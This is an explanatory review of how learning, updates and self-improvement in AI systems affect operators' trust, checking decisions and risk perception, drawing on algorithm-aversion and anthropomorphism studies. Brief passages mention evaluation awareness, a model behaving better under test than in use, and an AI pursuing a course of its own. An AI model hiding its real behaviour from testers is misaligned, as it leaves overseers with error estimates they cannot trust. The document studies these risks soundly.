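# How self-improvement and adaptability in AI systems affect operators' risk assessment

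## What changes in a self-improving or adaptive AI system, and who judges the risk?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system drafts a contract, flags a shadow on a scan or writes and runs code, a person decides what to do with the result. That person needs to know roughly how often the system is wrong and how carefully to check its output. With an ordinary machine, a track record can provide both. A pump that failed twice last year, for example, will probably fail about as often this year. A track record is a less reliable guide to AI systems because many of them change after people have formed an opinion of them. Some learn while in use, suppliers replace the underlying models, and the companies that build the models now use them to help develop the next ones. After such changes, part of the track record describes a version that is no longer in use.

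Adaptation is a change in an AI system's behaviour after deployment, whether through further training, stored memory or an update. Self-improvement is an AI system's contribution to making itself, or its successor, more capable. Each term covers more than one process, and how a person should respond depends on which process is occurring.

### Four kinds of change

*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on whether people follow advisers that learn. It uses a standard definition of machine learning, in which a program learns if its performance on some class of tasks improves with experience. It also distinguishes learning that ends before release from learning that continues afterwards.

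Training before release is the simpler case. Developers train the system until it reaches some performance threshold, then freeze it and ship it. It learns nothing from the people who use it, and its error rate stays the same as long as the kind of task does. But the tasks may change. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that detects types of virus and becomes less accurate as the virus mutates, even though nobody has changed the system.

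Berger and colleagues call learning during use continual learning. Developers need it when they have too little data before release, or when conditions and users vary too much for one frozen version. Some of these systems ask the user for explicit feedback, such as labels on data. Others improve without asking, as when a search engine reorders its results based on what people clicked, and the user may not know that anything has changed. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, allows for this. Under its definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which the Commission's *Recital 12* explains as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use.

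Memory is hard to classify. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, rank AI agents by capability and put memory and reflection one level below autonomous learning. But an assistant that stores notes can behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday, even with exactly the same model, because its notes have changed.

Supplier updates are more abrupt. The supplier retrains or replaces the model, and from some date every customer has a different system under the same name. If the supplier announces the date, users know when their experience became outdated. They still don't know whether the system got better or worse for their work, because an update that raises average performance can lower it on the one task a particular user cares about.

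Finally, an AI system can help build its successor by writing code, running experiments or grading training data. This does not change the deployed system, and its users receive the result later as an ordinary update. The company's safety staff worry about the speed of improvement, especially if the process becomes recursive, with each gain making the next one come sooner.

One product can combine all of these. A coding assistant, for example, can have a frozen model, a growing memory and frequent updates, and also write part of the software for its next version. Someone told only that "the system learns" therefore knows little about what changes in it.

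### Three meanings of self-awareness

People also describe AI systems as self-aware, and they may mean any of three things that have little to do with each other.

An AI system can estimate its own competence. For example, a diagnostic program may attach a confidence of 60% to a finding, or an assistant may decline a question as beyond its ability. Testers can score this ability to self-assess by checking whether about 60% of the findings marked 60% turn out to be right. If the estimates are good, users can rely on them to decide which outputs to check most carefully. Schlicker and colleagues list such uncertainty information among the evidence people can use to judge a system.

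Another is the system's recognition of its own situation, meaning that its behaviour depends on facts such as what kind of program it is, what tools it has, or whether the current task is real. The case that matters most for risk is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better under test than in use, its test error rate is too low to plan with. A model can be good at recognising its situation but bad at estimating its own competence, or the reverse.

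The last is the consciousness that people ascribe to a system. Because this ascription is a fact about the observer, researchers can study its effects without settling the open question of whether any AI system has experiences. Schlicker and colleagues make a related point about human-likeness in general. It can raise people's trust, but designers can give any system a human manner regardless of what it can do, so the manner may carry no information about reliability.

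### Operators, overseers and risk

An operator is a person who uses or supervises an AI system at work and can accept, correct or stop what it does. An overseer decides whether and how a system may be built or used; overseers include a company's safety staff, outside evaluators and regulators. (The AI Act has its own, quite different sense of "operator", which takes in providers, importers, distributors and other parties in the supply chain.)

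Schlicker and colleagues describe a typical operator's decision. According to a system's documentation, 5% of its recommendations are wrong, and the operator has to decide whether the one on the screen is among them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is an overseer that decides whether manufacturers may market medical devices. Manufacturers will want to improve AI devices that doctors already use, so the agency has to decide how much they can change without a new review. Its final guidance on this is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a manufacturer can set out future changes in a plan and, once the FDA has reviewed it, make those changes without a new marketing application for each. Other modifications can still require one. The FDA therefore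 has to judge versions of a device that do not exist yet, whereas an operator judges a single existing output.

Both of them are judging risk, which the European Commission's text of the AI Act defines as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is multiplication, so a 2% chance of losing $500 is a risk of $10. This suits an operator who makes hundreds of small, similar decisions, because over a month the results come close to the average. It suits an overseer less well when the harm could be large and irreversible. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million is also a risk of $10, but few regulators would treat it the same as a 2% chance of losing $500.

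Measured risk uses a probability calculated by auditing a sample of outputs and counting the errors. It is still an estimate, and it applies to the version and tasks that the testers examined. Perceived risk is how great a person believes the danger to be. It depends partly on perceived capability, which is what the person thinks the system can do rather than what tests show.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

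Schlicker and colleagues, following an older definition from research on organisations, define trust as a person's willingness to depend on a system whose failure would do harm. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which later work still builds on, defines trust as an attitude that precedes this willingness, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Both definitions treat trust as a state of mind, while reliance is whether the person then follows, checks or rejects the system's output.

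Lee and See stress the difference between trust and reliance. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude, which shapes an intention, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator can trust an automatic controller but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Schlicker and colleagues add the opposite case, in which someone under time pressure accepts an output without trusting it. Experimenters who record what people did with a system's advice have therefore measured reliance, and they need a further argument to infer trust.

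Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See describe two failures of calibration: overtrust, which leads to misuse, and distrust, which leads to disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

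A person can be well calibrated on average and still handle change badly. Lee and See define resolution as how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large improvement in the system barely changes the person's trust. They define temporal specificity as how closely trust follows changes in capability over time. Someone with low temporal specificity responds only to the long-run trend. This does little harm when the system is stable, but after a supplier replaces a model, that person's trust still reflects how the old one performed.

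Schlicker and colleagues' trustworthiness assessment model explains how a person arrives at a level of trust in a system. Nobody can observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly, so a person forms a perceived trustworthiness from cues such as accuracy figures in the manual, the look of the interface, a colleague's opinion or a certificate. The perception is accurate only if relevant cues exist and the person can access them, notices them and weighs them properly. Actual trustworthiness also depends on the person's standards. A system with 85% accuracy may be good enough for a novice who would do worse alone, but not for an expert who would do at least as well alone.

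Many of the cues come from other people. A designer's test results inform a certifier, the certifier's label informs a manager, and the manager's enthusiasm reaches the operator, who may never see the original figures. If the system changes, everyone after the designer can keep passing on an opinion of the old version. Schlicker and colleagues suggest putting an expiry date on some cues, such as performance figures. They also distinguish justified judgements from accurate ones, which matters for systems that change. If an operator makes sensible use of every cue she can get, her judgement can be justified but still wrong after an update that nobody told her about.

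Schlicker and colleagues are wary of the term "calibrated trust", partly because it is unclear how a degree of trust could correspond to a figure such as accuracy. The objection is fair for questionnaires, since a trust score of 5 out of 7 has no obvious equivalent error rate. It is much weaker when the comparison is between the error rate the operator believes in and the one an audit finds, because the consequences of the gap can then be estimated.

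### When a check is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that an action is wrong, $L$ the loss if a wrong action goes through, $d$ the chance that a check catches the error, and $k$ the cost of the check. The operator should check when

$$p \times L \times d > k.$$

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI agents that pass work to one another, gives a more general rule for choosing between a lighter and a heavier check. The heavier check is worth using if its extra cost is no more than the loss, times the probability of an error in the incoming work, times the added chance of catching that error. The rule also includes a discount for errors the agent itself makes after the check, since inspecting the input can't catch those.

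Suppose an agent processes invoices and gets 2% of them wrong. Each error costs $500. Checking an invoice costs $4 and catches 80% of errors, so each check saves an average of 0.02 × $500 × 0.8 = $8, and the operator should check every invoice. If the supplier then ships an update that cuts the error rate to 0.5%, each check saves only $2 on average, less than it costs, so the operator should stop checking.

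But suppose the update did nothing for invoices, and the operator stops checking anyway after reading the release notes. She saves $4 per action but gives up $8 of protection, a net loss of $4 per action, or $800 a day at 200 actions. Her own numbers look excellent because she no longer pays for checking and the work moves faster. The 3.2 extra errors a day surface later, quite possibly in someone else's work.

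| True error rate | Rate the operator believes in | What the operator does | Daily loss against the better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2% | Checks | $0 |
| 2% | 0.5% | Stops checking | $800 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | Stops checking | $0 |
| 0.5% | 2% | Checks | $400 |

Believing in an improvement that did not happen costs twice as much here as missing one that did. The exact ratio depends on the numbers, but Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, finds the same lopsidedness in a model where the worker chooses how many minutes to spend on checking. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a worker who thinks the system ten times more reliable than it is loses about 33 minutes per task once the missed errors are paid for. A worker who thinks it ten times less reliable loses about 7. (Both figures assume that the worker still does some checking.)

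Lijo, an independent researcher, also ran a small experiment on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting system erred ten times less often than it really did, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. This shows the mechanism at work in one model whose prompt spelled out the costs, but it isn't direct evidence of how human operators behave.

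In Lijo's model, a well-calibrated worker checks less as the system improves, and in the baseline version the reduced checking exactly offsets the improvement. With Lijo's example values, systems with error rates of 10% and 2% both lead to a shipped error rate of about 0.85%. The better system makes the work faster, but the shipped error rate falls only once the system's own error rate drops below 0.85% and the worker stops checking. The exact offset depends on how detection improves with time spent checking, and Lijo reports that it fails under other detection curves.

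When an operator's only choice is whether to check, the decision changes at a single error rate. In the invoice example, checking breaks even at an error rate of 1%. An improvement from 5% to 1.2% should change nothing about what the operator does, while one from 1.1% to 0.9% should end checking entirely. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that such jumps are to be expected when a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. For any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work given to the AI, so the best share is nearly always none or all. Tiny differences in the worker's or the system's ability can therefore produce quite different behaviour.

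Huang and colleagues also ask whose loss goes into the calculation. If the invoice operator bears only $200 of each $500 loss, a check is worth $3.20 to her and $8 to her employer. She rationally skips it, even though her view of the error rate is accurate. Better calibration would not help, so the employer would have to change what she stands to lose.

The rule omits repair costs and the accumulation of errors. Fixing a caught error still costs money, so $L$ should be the loss minus the cost of repair. A $50 repair lowers the check's value from $8 to $7.20. Errors can also accumulate. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* models pipelines in which each step takes the previous step's output as its input, so the error rate depends on the checking. If 2% of steps introduce new errors and a check catches 80% of inherited ones, its formula gives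 a long-run error rate of about 2.5%. With no check, errors carry forward until every output is wrong. An operator who treated the 2.5% as a fixed property of the system would therefore badly underestimate the value of the check.

The hardest quantity to measure is $p$, and it has to be measured again after an update. Lijo gives a formula for the simplest kind of evidence, an unbroken run of correct outputs under audit. To conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than the 1% break-even point, the invoice operator needs 299 correct outputs in a row, or about a day and a half of work. This assumes that the audit catches every error; if it catches only 80% of them, the operator needs a run of 373. Even with a perfect audit, a system whose error rate really has fallen to 0.5% would produce 299 correct outputs in a row only about 22% of the time. Most systems that have improved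 this much would therefore fail the test and need a longer one that allows a few errors. If the supplier ships another update in the meantime, the count starts again, because the earlier audits describe the earlier version.

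## Do people rely more on a system they have seen learn?

Most operators decide whether to keep relying on a system after watching it work for a while and noticing some of its mistakes, rather than by auditing several hundred outputs. Psychologists study this decision in research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a person's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. One possible explanation is that people expect a person to learn from mistakes and a program to repeat them. If so, people who see a system improve should rely on it more, and in the main experiments on this question they do. It is harder to tell whether the extra reliance is justified, because the researchers measured how much people relied on the system, not how well it performed afterwards.

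### What people conclude from an algorithm's mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), after five experiments with about 2,400 people. In the main task, participants played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real past students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same application data. One group first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, a second made 15 forecasts of its own and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students.

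The model's forecasts were more accurate than human forecasts in all five experiments. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on the admissions task and 90–97% more on ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than participants who hadn't. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even they bet on it less often than participants who hadn't seen its results, although in one of the four experiments with this comparison the difference could be due to chance.

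Confidence followed the same pattern. On the admissions task, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, and people who had seen only the model's forecasts rated theirs at 2.49. People did not reliably lose confidence in themselves after seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's.

Part of this loss of confidence corrected an overestimate. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had watched the model expected about 15. The true figure was 6. People who had watched the model were also less willing to bet on it, even though it was still the better choice, because the human forecasters ranked only about 2 states exactly right.

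Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to compare the human forecaster with the model on specific abilities, on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). Across four experiments, average ratings ranged from 3.67 to 3.91 for "learning from mistakes" and from 3.63 to 3.85 for "getting better with practice". These ratings were fair to the model, a formula that the researchers had fitted to past data before the experiment began, but generous to the humans. In one experiment, all 206 participants practised on 15 students with feedback, and their average error fell only from 29.1 percentiles during practice to 28.6 afterwards. Participants may, however, have been thinking of years of practice rather than half an hour.

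These ratings were exploratory, and the experiments do not show that beliefs about learning cause the aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that convincing people that models can learn might reduce it. In their follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they instead let participants adjust the algorithm's forecasts, which made participants considerably more willing to use it.

### An adviser that improves during the task

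Berger and colleagues tested the learning explanation directly. Participants recruited on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk imagined running a call centre and estimated how many calls would come in on a given day. They knew that an average day brought 5,000 calls and saw six pieces of information about the day, such as the weekday, recent sales and whether a promotion was running. After eight training rounds, each ending with the true number, they made a ninth estimate that determined their bonus.

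An adviser also made estimates. Three of the six groups were told it was an "Industry Expert" and three that it was "Prediction Software", but the label did not affect its estimates. Two groups saw the adviser only in the ninth round, so they knew nothing about its accuracy. Two others saw its estimates throughout training, with errors that varied between 4.5% and 6.3% without a trend. The last two also saw its estimates throughout training, but its error fell every round, from 12.0% to 4.5%. Both versions had an error of 4.5% in the eighth round, but the improving adviser had a higher average error over all eight rounds, 6.3% against 5.5%.

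In the ninth round, participants made an estimate, saw the adviser's and then gave a final answer. From these three numbers the team calculated the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{adviser's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who starts at 5,000 calls, is advised 5,400 and settles on 5,300 has moved three quarters of the way towards the advice, a weight of 75%. Ignoring the advice gives 0% and adopting it gives 100%. The table shows the averages for the 452 people in the analysis, with group sizes in brackets.

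| What participants had seen of the adviser | Industry Expert | Prediction Software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 58.0% (68) | 74.6% (83) |
| Eight estimates without improvement | 64.2% (72) | 39.9% (70) |
| Eight estimates with steady improvement | 54.9% (70) | 63.6% (89) |

People who knew nothing about the adviser showed no aversion to software. If anything, they gave it more weight than the expert, although that difference could be chance. Seeing software make errors without improving reduced the weight people gave it by 35 percentage points, while seeing it improve reduced that weight by only 11. Visible improvement therefore prevented about two thirds of the loss, even though the participants who saw it also saw the worst single error shown to any group.

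People did not rely more on the human expert when the expert improved. They gave the expert's advice 9 points less weight with improvement than without, but comparisons between these groups have a standard error of around 12 points, so the difference may be noise. Berger and colleagues had predicted that the effect would occur only for software, reasoning that people already expect humans to learn.

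The gap between improving and non-improving software is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the gap between non-improving software and the equally accurate expert, which is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, is significant only at the 10% level. The analysis excludes 184 of the 636 people who finished because they failed an attention check, entered implausibly low numbers or answered too fast or too slowly. It also keeps weights below 0% and above 100%, which other researchers often trim, so a few extreme answers can shift a group's average.

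The improvement was also unusually steady, whereas real systems that learn in use can get worse for a time. Berger and colleagues say they don't know how bad an adviser's early errors can be before people give up on it. Participants had to continue to the ninth round, but an operator who saw a 12% error on the first day could have switched the software off.

### A written record of improvement

Most people read about a system's improvement in release notes or marketing material rather than watching it happen round by round. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) tested this case in seven preregistered studies, also with participants from Mechanical Turk.

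In one study, participants read that either a psychologist or an algorithm evaluated personality traits and was right 80% of the time. Although the record was the same, they rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.77 out of 7 and the algorithm's at 4.48. They also trusted the psychologist slightly more.

The next study, with 400 people, changed how the record looked. Some participants again saw only "80% correct, 20% incorrect". Others saw three lines of figures:

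- First 3 months: 60% correct
- First 6 months: 70% correct
- First year: 80% correct

Average trust in the algorithm was 5.00 out of 7 with the three lines and 4.48 with the single figure. Trust in the psychologist was almost the same in both cases (4.97 and 4.96). The improving record therefore raised trust in the algorithm to about the level of trust in the psychologist. Ratings of the algorithm's ability to learn from mistakes also rose.

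Because people can report trust without acting on it, Reich and colleagues then had 300 people choose between a psychologist's evaluation and an algorithm's, with a possible $1 bonus for picking the accurate one. The share choosing the algorithm was 26.7% when participants knew nothing about its record, 50.5% when they saw the flat 80% record, and 66.3% when they saw the improving record.

Giving participants any record for the algorithm accounted for 24 percentage points of the increase, and showing improvement added another 16. Reich and colleagues had not expected the first effect. They suggest that people may take any record as a hint that the algorithm has improved over its lifetime. A simpler explanation is that participants may just have liked having a number, because the psychologist had no record in any version and they were comparing a known 80% with an unknown quantity.

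Another possible objection is that three lines of figures look more thorough than one. To avoid this problem, Reich and colleagues varied only the description. In a study about online dating, all participants read that last year's recommendations were a good match 85% of the time. Trust averaged 4.47 for a "traditional analytical algorithm", 5.05 for a "machine learning algorithm" described as learning more with each mistake, and 5.00 for a psychologist with the same record. The word "traditional" may have made the first algorithm sound outdated, so the team dropped it, along with the explanation of machine learning, in a study about judging the quality of an artwork. In that study, 43.6% of participants let an "algorithm" make the estimate for them, and 66.7% let a "machine learning algorithm" do so.

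This last result is the most troubling for anyone who wants trust to follow reliability. Participants had no figures on accuracy and no evidence of improvement, yet the two words moved the choice by 23 points, more than the improving record had in the psychologist study. People also seem to read too much into the words, which apply equally well to a frozen model and to one that learns in use. Reich and colleagues recommend the label to marketers because, they say, nearly all algorithms on the market now update constantly, but an operator would still need to know whether her own system does.

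### Was the extra trust justified?

Trust in an improving system can be justified. Read literally, the figures in the personality studies are cumulative, since the "first 6 months" include the first three. If cases were spread evenly over the year, the improving algorithm must have been right 80% of the time in months four to six to raise its half-year average to 70%, and 90% of the time in the second half to reach 80% overall. There is no reason to expect more than 80% from the algorithm with the flat record. A reader who worked this out would be right to trust the improving algorithm more, because its current error rate was half as high.

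A difference of that size can decide whether checking saves money. If a wrong output costs $20 and a $2 check catches 80% of errors, checking saves money at an error rate of 20% but not at 10%. The choice depends on whether the operator reads "80%" accuracy as the year's average or the current rate, and the wording doesn't make that clear to a reader in a hurry.

However, the participants' answers do not fit this calculation well, because the same three lines should have raised trust in the psychologist too, and they didn't. Perhaps participants already assumed that a psychologist who was right 80% of the time over a year had been getting better, so they learned nothing new from the details. Or perhaps they did no arithmetic and took the record as a sign that the algorithm could change.

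The final study by Reich and colleagues, with 800 people, comes closer to separating these possibilities. In the improving version, an algorithm that picked art for an online gallery had sold 55% of its choices two years ago, 60% last year and 65% so far this year. The flat version gave a single figure of 65% for the two years. Both algorithms therefore had the same current rate, but the improving one had done somewhat worse over the whole period.

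Participants leaned further towards the algorithm when its record showed improvement. On a scale from 0 (prefer the human curator) to 100 (prefer the algorithm), the average was 47.73 with the improving record and 40.95 with the flat one. Both averages were below the midpoint, so participants still favoured the curator overall. The effect was similar at low stakes, where people would only look at the chosen piece, and at higher stakes, where they had a 10% chance of receiving a poster of it, though even the higher stakes were mild.

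The effect was about 0.26 standard deviations, compared with about 0.43 for trust in the personality study. The comparison is rough because the tasks and questions differed, but a smaller effect is what one would expect if part of the earlier effect came from better current accuracy and the rest from the improvement itself. Responding to the improvement itself could also be sensible if people were extrapolating and expected the algorithm to reach 70% next year, but that would be a good guess only if its developers were still training it.

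For the call-centre experiment, a benchmark is available. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate mixture gives the adviser a weight of

$$w = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2},$$

where $a$ is the person's typical error and $b$ the adviser's. In a pretest by Berger and colleagues, people's own estimates were off by 5.5% on average. The adviser that did not improve was off by the same amount, so it deserved a weight of about 50%. The improving one deserved about 60% if its latest error of 4.5% is the right guide, or 43% if its average over all eight rounds is.

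Participants gave the improving software 63.6%, close to what its latest error warranted, and the non-improving software 39.9%, somewhat less than its error warranted. This suggests that people who saw the software learn did not overtrust it, while those who saw no improvement relied too little on software that was as good as they were. Each group average is uncertain by eight or nine points, so neither difference from the warranted level is firm. The clearest departure is the 74.6% that people gave software they knew nothing about, which is more than either version warranted.

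Berger and colleagues made the two advisers' errors equal in the eighth round so that a better last impression could not explain the result, but this controls only for the last round. The improving adviser's errors averaged 4.75% over the final four rounds and were still getting smaller. The other adviser's errors had no trend, so the best guess for its next error was around 5.5%. Anyone who considered several recent rounds therefore had a fair reason to prefer the improving adviser.

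People may also be following a simpler rule, comparing the AI's error with the error they expect from a human. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) describes two forecasting experiments in which aversion disappeared as the AI's error got smaller or the human's got larger. Aversion appeared when the AI's error was larger than people expected from a human forecaster, but not when the AI only did worse than they had expected it to. This contradicts the common view, which Berger and colleagues share, that people turn against algorithms because they had expected perfection. The simpler rule would also explain much of the call-centre result without any beliefs about learning, because the improving software ended up more accurate than a typical participant, while the other software was only about as accurate. Telling the two explanations apart would require testing software that improves but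 stays less accurate than a person.

Both sets of experiments mainly measured how much people relied on a system, not whether those who relied more on an improving system ended up with fewer errors. Berger and colleagues recorded how far people moved towards the advice. Reich and colleagues recorded ratings and choices, and in the choice studies they paid everyone the bonuses regardless of what they had picked.

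### Repeated decisions, chatbots and professionals

All of these experiments end in a single decision. Participants in the admissions study had to choose one forecaster in advance for all ten students, and the call-centre managers made only one estimate that counted. Operators usually make a new decision for each output, and people may react differently to errors when they can change their minds later.

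Lin, in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, looked at 221,000 decisions about insulin doses, which patients could make with or without an algorithm. Patients reduced their use of the algorithm after its mistakes by less than they increased it after their own. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people judged an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than their own.

Lin then found both patterns in a laboratory experiment. People were more forgiving of human mistakes in one-off decisions, as Dietvorst and colleagues had found, but more forgiving of the algorithm's mistakes in repeated decisions. Lin concludes that feedback on performance is not the fundamental cause of algorithm aversion, and that it may even increase reliance over repeated use. The seminar abstract reporting this work gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so it can't show how much the difference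 matters in practice. Field data also mix influences that an experiment would separate. For example, patients who distrusted the algorithm from the start may have used it too rarely to see many of its mistakes.

If the finding holds up, it weakens the case for advertising improvement to operators who use a system every day, because they may not have the aversion that the advertising is meant to overcome. Rising reliance would also be poor evidence that people have noticed a system learning. For example, a patient can start to rely more on an unchanged algorithm because a few doses she chose herself went wrong.

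Aversion may also be weaker than it was in 2015, when few people had used a chatbot. In a preregistered experiment, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) asked people to judge whether answers to five economic questions were correct, and told them the answers came from either human economists or AI chatbots. Participants did not systematically favour the economists. The paper's literature review also reports that early studies found fairly consistent aversion, while later ones had mixed or null results.

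Antoniou did not vary whether the chatbot had made mistakes or improved, so the study did not test the learning effect. Participants had not seen the source's past performance, and Berger and colleagues also found no aversion in that situation. Still, Antoniou's result makes one earlier finding less certain to apply now. In the personality study with 400 people, an improving record raised trust in the algorithm to the level of trust in a human. If people now start at that level, the same record could add less, or it could raise their trust in the system above their trust in an equally accurate person.

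There is less evidence on professionals. Berger and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, so findings from crowd workers may not apply to radiologists or loan officers. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* combines two randomised experiments with a field study and interviews in financial technology, where experts assess investments using both explicit knowledge, which they can write down, and tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to put into words. The experts believed that AI could use explicit knowledge effectively but were less confident that it could use tacit knowledge, and their willingness to accept its advice depended on what it advised. Professionals like these might discount even a real record of improvement if they think the system has improved only at using explicit knowledge.

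## Does an AI that seems to have a mind look safer or more dangerous?

People believe that AI systems can plan, understand, want or feel, as well as learn, and these beliefs can change how risky a system looks whether or not they are true. Psychologists call the habit of ascribing human characteristics to things anthropomorphism. In some experiments it made people calmer around a machine, while in others it made the machine look threatening or was associated with people using its advice less. The results are mixed partly because "having a mind" covers two different beliefs.

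### Planning and feeling

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked visitors to a website to compare pairs of characters drawn from a set of 13, including a baby, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey dealt with one question, such as which of the two was more likely to be able to feel pain. The 2,399 completed surveys covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgements. Gray and colleagues then used factor analysis, which finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together, to see how many dimensions lay behind the 18 capacities.

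Respondents judged the characters' minds along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience, the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, joy, consciousness and six other capacities. Agency, the capacity to plan and act, included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. A character could rate high on one dimension and low on the other. For example, respondents gave God a great deal of agency but hardly any experience.

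Emotion recognition belongs to agency, separate from the capacity to feel emotion. This distinction is useful for AI because a chatbot can seem to understand a user's distress without seeming able to feel any itself.

Agency and experience were linked to different moral judgements. Respondents' choices about which of two characters more deserved punishment for causing a death correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). Their choices about which character it would be more painful to harm correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). These correlations are based on average ratings of only 13 characters, and nobody asked respondents which character was more dangerous.

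Still, agency could push a judgement of danger either way. A system that seems able to plan looks less likely to blunder, but also more able to do something that nobody asked for. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) argue in *The Mind in the Machine* that people trust a machine more to do its intended job well, whatever the job is, if it seems to have a mind. Their example is a robot built to kill, which should seem more lethal and more sinister if it appears to think.

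An operator can believe that a system's intelligence makes it both less prone to ordinary errors and more dangerous. Suppose she thinks a system makes an ordinary error in 2% of cases, at a cost of $500, so that the risk is $10 per case. After coming to see it as an intelligent agent, she lowers her estimate of ordinary errors to 1%, but now also sees a 0.1% chance that it will pursue a course of its own and do $20,000 of damage. The risk she perceives rises to $25 per case, even though she expects half as many ordinary errors.

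Apparent feelings are an equally ambiguous sign of safety. An AI that seems to have feelings may seem to care about the person it advises, but it may also seem moody or biased, which are bad qualities in a source of facts.

### Human-like cars and financial advisers

Waytz and colleagues tested their argument with 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. Another had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The third group had the same autonomous car, but with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice that gave the explanations. On the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car in a crash the researchers had made almost impossible to avoid.

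People in the talking car trusted it more than people in the silent autonomous car trusted theirs, by 0.48 standard deviations on a measure that combined questionnaires with physical reactions. The two groups' physical reactions, measured by heart rate and how startled people looked on video, differed by 0.68 standard deviations, but their questionnaire answers did not reliably differ. People also blamed the talking car less for the crash, by 0.44 standard deviations.

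Iris drove no better than the silent car, so better driving can't explain the extra calm. But staying calm in a crash is very different from neglecting to supervise, and drivers in both autonomous cars looked away from the simulator less than 3% of the time. The experiment is also mostly about agency, because Waytz and colleagues measured how much of a mind people saw in the car by asking how smart it was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route.

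In a more recent experiment, reported in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, over 90% of them in the United States, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, either the name David or a code number, and either a warm, chatty style or a procedural one. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how human-like the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation. The trust questions measured cognitive trust (belief in the chatbot's competence) separately from affective trust (a sense of its warmth and goodwill).

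Reani and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphism reduces perceived risk through trust, but their detailed figures support this less well. The chatbot's design did not reliably change either kind of trust. It made the adviser seem only slightly more human-like. The chatty style added 0.29 points, the photo added 0.20 and the name added almost nothing.

Most of the analysis therefore compares people by how human-like they found the adviser, whichever version they had used. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness was associated with 0.084 points *more* perceived risk, a small figure that is the sum of two opposing associations. People who found the adviser more human-like also thought it more competent, which was associated with lower perceived risk (0.218 × −0.320, or about −0.070). Among people who thought it equally competent, those who found it more human-like perceived more risk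 (+0.154).

The balance depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. The table gives the change in perceived risk for each extra point of human-likeness.

| Self-rated financial knowledge | Through belief in competence | Direct association | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (2.29 out of 7) | −0.093 | +0.042 | −0.051 |
| High (5.63 out of 7) | −0.060 | +0.161 | +0.101 |

The sums leave out a small path through affective trust, which would add roughly 0.03 to each row. With it, the total is close to zero for people with little financial knowledge. People with more knowledge saw somewhat more risk in an adviser that seemed human, although believing it was competent was still associated with seeing less risk. It is uncertain whether the direct association differs between the two groups, because the result is statistically significant under some of Reani and colleagues' model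 setups but not others.

Even if every link in this chain were causal, the chatbot's design would have little effect. The fully human-like version scored 0.57 points higher on human-likeness than the fully machine-like one. Multiplying the effects along the chain, I estimate that this difference would raise cognitive trust by 0.12 points and lower perceived risk by 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. An effect this small would be hard to detect with about 157 people per version and unlikely to change anyone's investment.

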